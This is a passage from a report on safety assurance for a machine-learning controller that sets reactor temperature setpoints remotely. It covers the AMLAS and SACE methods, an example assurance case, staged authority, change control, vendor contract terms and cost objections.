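3. **Data management.** They check that the training data include reactive materials and warm cooling water.
4. **Learning.** The vendor trains the model and records its choices and internal tests.
5. **Verification.** Engineers test the trained model against the requirements from stage 2.
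6. **Deployment.** They connect the model to the plant's other equipment and test the combination.

Scoping affects the cost most. AMLAS allows engineers to set less demanding requirements for the model if components without machine learning provide redundancy. The command check and the trip can therefore reduce what the vendor has to prove about a neural network. Human oversight can also justify less demanding requirements, but under AMLAS engineers should allow for automation bias.

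AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples before deployment. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt it to models that learn by trial and error. They point out that engineers can rarely call a single action safe or unsafe, so the requirements have to cover sequences of actions. This would help with a model that swings the reactor's temperature through setpoints that each look acceptable. They also replace the usual datasets with plans for training, internal testing and verification, and an independent team writes the verification plan. They treat a simulator as a source of data, so it has to reproduce real behaviour and cover the operating conditions. A reactor simulator that left out the heat of the reaction would fail the first requirement.

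One assurance method has been demonstrated on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its destination on at least 60% of its missions. A plant would need far stricter requirements and evidence from real equipment.

The latest version of *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight stages for assuring a component in its surroundings, from defining the operating context to verifying the complete system. It splits the safety claim in two: the system is safe within its defined context, and it remains safe outside it. For the second part, engineers have to show that the system detects the boundary of that context, crosses it safely and has a strategy for minimising risk outside it. On the night of the trip, a new raw material took the reactor outside the conditions its engineers had considered,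 and none of the software detected this.

SACE assumes that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe". *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) says that SACE encourages simulation-based testing but gives little guidance on how to do it. SACE also covers only work done before deployment, and many of the problems with a remote model begin afterwards, so the reactor's owner would have to add rules for updates, monitoring and withdrawal.

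The closest industrial examples come from the nuclear sector. *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) reviews the team's experience of applying SACE to a robotic glovebox for handling nuclear material. *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025) describes a related project at the University of York, which presented the project's work on a robotic arm to regulators and industry in January 2025.

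The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) then examined two proposals to use AI to analyse images, with York among its partners. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, though this is not a formal regulatory position. For now, ONR expects each application to need its own evidence framework. None of these projects controls a chemical process, so the reactor's owner would have to adapt the methods with little precedent.

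### A case for the reactor

Suppose the plant has approved a risk of overheating without a shutdown once every 1,000 years. The top claim could then be: "With version 7 of the model, raw materials from three named suppliers and cooling water between 10 and 24 °C, remote setpoint control does not raise the risk above the approved level." This claim rests on eight smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Who produces it | What would defeat it |
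|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazards:** engineers have found the ways remote control could overheat the reactor | STPA, reviewed by operators | Plant, with the vendor | A near miss with a cause missing from the analysis |
| **Accepted commands:** each one leaves enough cooling | Tests of the command check against separate calculations | Integrator; a second engineer supplies the expected answers | Fouled heat exchanger, or an analysis from another batch |
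| **Loss of connection:** the reactor stays safe at every stage of a batch | Disconnection tests, including long outages | Plant and integrator | A stage in which the fallback leaves unreacted material |
| **Independence:** nothing that causes a demand can disable the trip | Review of sensors, wiring, power and passwords | Independent assessor | A shared thermometer, or a recipe database the model can edit |
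| **Demand frequency:** at most 0.2 a year | Trip records and peak temperatures | Plant | Too many batches above 100 °C |
| **Model identity:** only version 7 writes setpoints | Signed outputs and nightly replays | Vendor signs, plant compares | A replay that gives different setpoints |
| **Operators:** they can take over in time | Timed simulator exercises that include wrong advice | Plant | Exercises that take longer than the process allows |
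| **Records:** an investigator can rerun any decision | Replays of randomly chosen past decisions | Plant and vendor | A missing input or model version |

The trip has a 0.005 probability of failure, so a limit of 0.2 demands a year corresponds to 0.001 events a year. By the rule of three, the plant would need 15 years without a demand to confirm from the trip's record alone that it meets this limit.

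Counting batches that pass 100 °C is quicker. If peak temperatures follow the bell curve assumed earlier, about 3 batches in 90 would pass 100 °C at the original demand rate, and about 11 at one demand a year. An alarm set to sound at eight such batches would give a false alarm in about 1% of 90-batch periods and detect the higher rate in almost nine out of ten. But a model right at the limit of 0.2 demands a year would trigger it in only about one period in eight. The engineers should therefore also track the average peak, because an increase of about 1.4 °C is enough to reach the limit.

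The claims also depend on one another. If an assessor found that one demand in 50 also disabled the trip, as in the earlier example, the plant would be allowed only one demand every 25 years, and the reactor would miss its target even without the AI.

This case relies heavily on equipment that contains no AI. According to ONR, research has not yet found suitable ways to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but plants can use AI successfully in many applications if they combine it with other technology.

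### Staged authority

A plant can give the model limited control instead of rejecting it or giving it full control. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a consultancy report for ONR, proposes introducing simpler and less critical systems first, and testing assurance methods on AI with limited control before attempting full autonomy. The same approach can work for a single model. The numbers below are examples for this reactor, which runs one batch a day.

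| Stage | Conditions for moving up | Triggers for moving down |
|---|---|---|
| **No output used:** the gateway stores setpoints without forwarding them | 90 batches covering all three suppliers; at most one late answer in 1,000; engineers have simulated every setpoint more than 3 °C from the operators' choice | Already the lowest stage |
| **Advice only:** operators decide whether to use each recommendation | 90 more batches; operators catch nine in ten planted errors on a simulator; the fallback passes all disconnection tests | An unexplained replay difference stops the advice |
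| **Narrow closed loop:** the model can set 80 to 84 °C | 365 batches, including a summer; fewer than eight above 100 °C in any 90; no demand caused by a setpoint | Two missed updates, an unapproved model or a wrong batch number starts the fallback; a trip returns the model to advice only |
| **Wider closed loop:** engineers widen the range by 2 °C at a time, up to 70 to 90 °C | Highest stage | The same triggers; eight batches in 90 above 100 °C also return the model to the narrow range |

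The share of planted errors that operators catch is a better test of whether to give the model more control than the share of recommendations they accept, because an operator who approves everything would score 100% on the second measure. The switch from the model to the fallback should be automatic, but a person should decide when to switch back. Otherwise an unreliable connection could switch the reactor repeatedly between the two.

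Some vendors propose much shorter trials. Imubit's *Advanced Process Control, Reinvented with AI* allows one to two weeks for running a model without letting it write setpoints, and acknowledges that its suggested success criteria are not universal formal benchmarks. At the reactor, two weeks would cover 14 batches. Even if all 14 went well, the model could still cause a problem in nearly one batch in five. After 90 good batches, that figure drops to about one in 30.

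*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), would be stricter about the later stages. It advises that monitoring, analytics and business systems should be able to observe a plant but not command it. A strict reading would keep an optimiser in advisory mode. The owner could argue that the model is a control system, that it can request changes to only one setpoint, and that the local command check writes the new value. That argument belongs in the assurance case, where a security specialist can challenge it.

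### Change control

The assurance case covers version 7 at a particular plant, so the owner needs a rule for what happens when either changes. ONR warns that unintentional changes can invalidate earlier assurance claims and recommends secure, traceable updates.

| Change | Review | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| The model chooses another setpoint in its permitted range | None | None |
| The vendor changes server software but not the model | Confirm that the model file is identical | Replay 200 old sets of readings |
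| The vendor retrains the model or changes its training data | Compare old and new behaviour, including average peak temperature | Replays and simulated emergencies, then 30 batches with no output used |
| A technician recalibrates or replaces a sensor | Find out whether the model uses it | Compare setpoints before and after |
| The plant buys from a new supplier | Measure the material's reactivity and update the command check | Simulated batches, then real ones under the fallback |
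| Deposits reduce the cooling capacity | Measure the capacity and tighten the command check | Retest the check |
| Anyone edits the command check or the trip | Independent review | Retest the edited system and its connections |

Sensor maintenance is on the list because correcting a sensor can change the process, as the chiller in the commercial buildings showed.

Under these rules, a vendor that retrained the model every month could never put a new version in control of the process, because the 30 trial batches take a month. The owner should ask for one or two releases a year, or keep using an approved version while engineers test the next one.

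An urgent security update is harder to schedule. Waiting leaves a known weakness open, while installing the update immediately puts untested software in charge. The NCSC calls a decision not to update for operational reasons "self-established obsolescence", so simply refusing the update isn't a good long-term answer. The reactor's owner could instead follow these steps:

1. The fallback controller takes over, and the plant blocks commands from the remote service.
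2. The vendor installs the security fix without retraining the model, and confirms that the model file is unchanged.
3. The plant replays 200 old sets of readings.
4. If the setpoints match, the model returns to the narrow range while engineers complete the review within a week.
5. If the fix also changes the model, it goes through the same trial as any retrained version.

If the vendor patches the server without warning, the identity check should reject the new software's first command and start the fallback. This works only if the fallback can run the reactor for days. A plant with a poor fallback would be under pressure to approve every patch quickly, whatever its written procedure.

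### Contract terms

Much of the evidence sits with the vendor, but ONR makes clear that a nuclear operator keeps legal accountability even if it delegates some governance to suppliers. It also warns that intellectual property can restrict the evidence they provide, and advises operators to consider this early. For the reactor, the contract should cover at least the following:

- **Notice.** The vendor announces model changes 30 days ahead and security fixes as soon as it can. It also reports dangerous behaviour at other plants.
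- **Version retention.** The vendor keeps each version, with the software and settings needed to run it, for at least three years after its last command. A longer period would be safer, because an injured worker's three years to sue may start later.
- **Records.** The plant receives a signed record with every setpoint and can get the vendor's logs within a day of an incident.
- **Audit rights.** An independent investigator can examine the model and its development records on the vendor's premises, under a confidentiality agreement.
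- **On-site fallback.** The fallback and the command check keep working without the vendor's servers or a current subscription.
- **Exit.** The vendor gives a year's notice before ending the service and hands over the plant's data and records. An independent party holds a working copy of the model in case the vendor goes bankrupt.

The NCSC recommends using contracts to control updates, access, monitoring and digital forensics, and keeping those contracts flexible enough for security requirements to change. It also tells plants to include suppliers in their isolation plans, because the vendor's engineers may have to come to the site if a remote connection is cut.

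### Matching the effort to the danger

The full case would be excessive for many cooling systems. Adelard grades AI by its autonomy, the effect of its failures on safety functions and how easily other equipment or people can detect those failures. Under this scheme, an optimiser for an office building's cooling has a low failure impact if it cannot affect a safety function. Failures of the reactor's model would rate at least medium, because the model affects safety by causing demands on the trip and a wrong setpoint of 88 °C can look plausible.

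Adelard leaves the frequency of failures out of this grading because it is hard to estimate for AI. The reactor's owner must still account for it, since the approved risk depends on the number of demands.

| | Office building's cooling | Reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Likely result of a bad setpoint | Uncomfortable rooms, wasted energy | Overheating that only the trip may stop |
| Written case | Two pages, reviewed by the building's engineer | All eight claims, reviewed independently |
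| Before closed-loop control | Two weeks of advice and a fallback test | 180 batches |
| After retraining | A week of closer monitoring | Replays, simulations and 30 batches with no output used |
| Essential contract terms | Notice, fallback and exit | All six |

The building's owner still has to show that the optimiser cannot affect anything critical. If the same chillers also cool a clinic or a server room, the optimiser could do more harm than making rooms uncomfortable, so the assurance case needs more evidence.

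### Objections

People who write assurance cases usually want the system approved. The vendor wants to sell it and the plant's managers may already have paid for it, so they may collect favourable test results and overlook unfavourable ones. A long document can make a weak argument look thorough. In the related field of security, *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) found a notable absence of quality-assurance measures in the literature on assurance cases.

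The best remedy is to make someone responsible for looking for flaws in the safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) provides templates for defeaters (reasons the case might be wrong) and reports two workshops on them, attended by UK defence staff and experts from the United States and Germany. At the reactor, the reviewer should not report to the project's manager and should be able to stop the model moving up a stage. Triggers fixed in advance also help, because nobody can then argue that the eighth hot batch doesn't count. Reviewers will still miss problems that nobody has imagined, but without a written case, the same people would approve the model and leave fewer written reasons for others to challenge.

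Small firms have a stronger complaint about cost. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) describes assuring the safety of systems that combine software and physical equipment as expensive, slow and labour-intensive. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a car's emergency brake and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) warns that companies new to security cases have to learn and develop much of the method themselves.

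Sharing the work among plants would help. If the vendor's part of the case took 2,000 hours and served fifty plants, each plant's share would be 40 hours. Windmann and colleagues kept their robustness card light so that ordinary industrial projects could use it. But only the plant can measure its own cooling capacity and check its own trip. A small firm that cannot afford the assurance work could keep the model in advisory mode or use a simpler optimiser that its engineers can read. A reactor is no less dangerous when a small firm owns it, so cost is a poor reason to allow closed-loop control without the evidence.

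During a delay, the plant forgoes energy savings, and a good model might make a reactor safer. However, a plant can get much of the benefit by using the model in advisory mode, as Google's data centres did.

To estimate the safety side of the tradeoff, suppose a good model would halve the demands on the reactor's trip from 0.1 to 0.05 a year, while a bad one would raise them to one a year. With the same trip, delaying the good model by a year adds 0.00025 expected overheating events, while running the bad model for a year adds 0.0045, or 18 times as many. If a year of trials would reveal which model the plant had, waiting would be safer whenever the chance of a bad model was above about 5%. For an office building, where neither model is likely to hurt anyone, the lost energy savings matter more, and a short trial makes sense.
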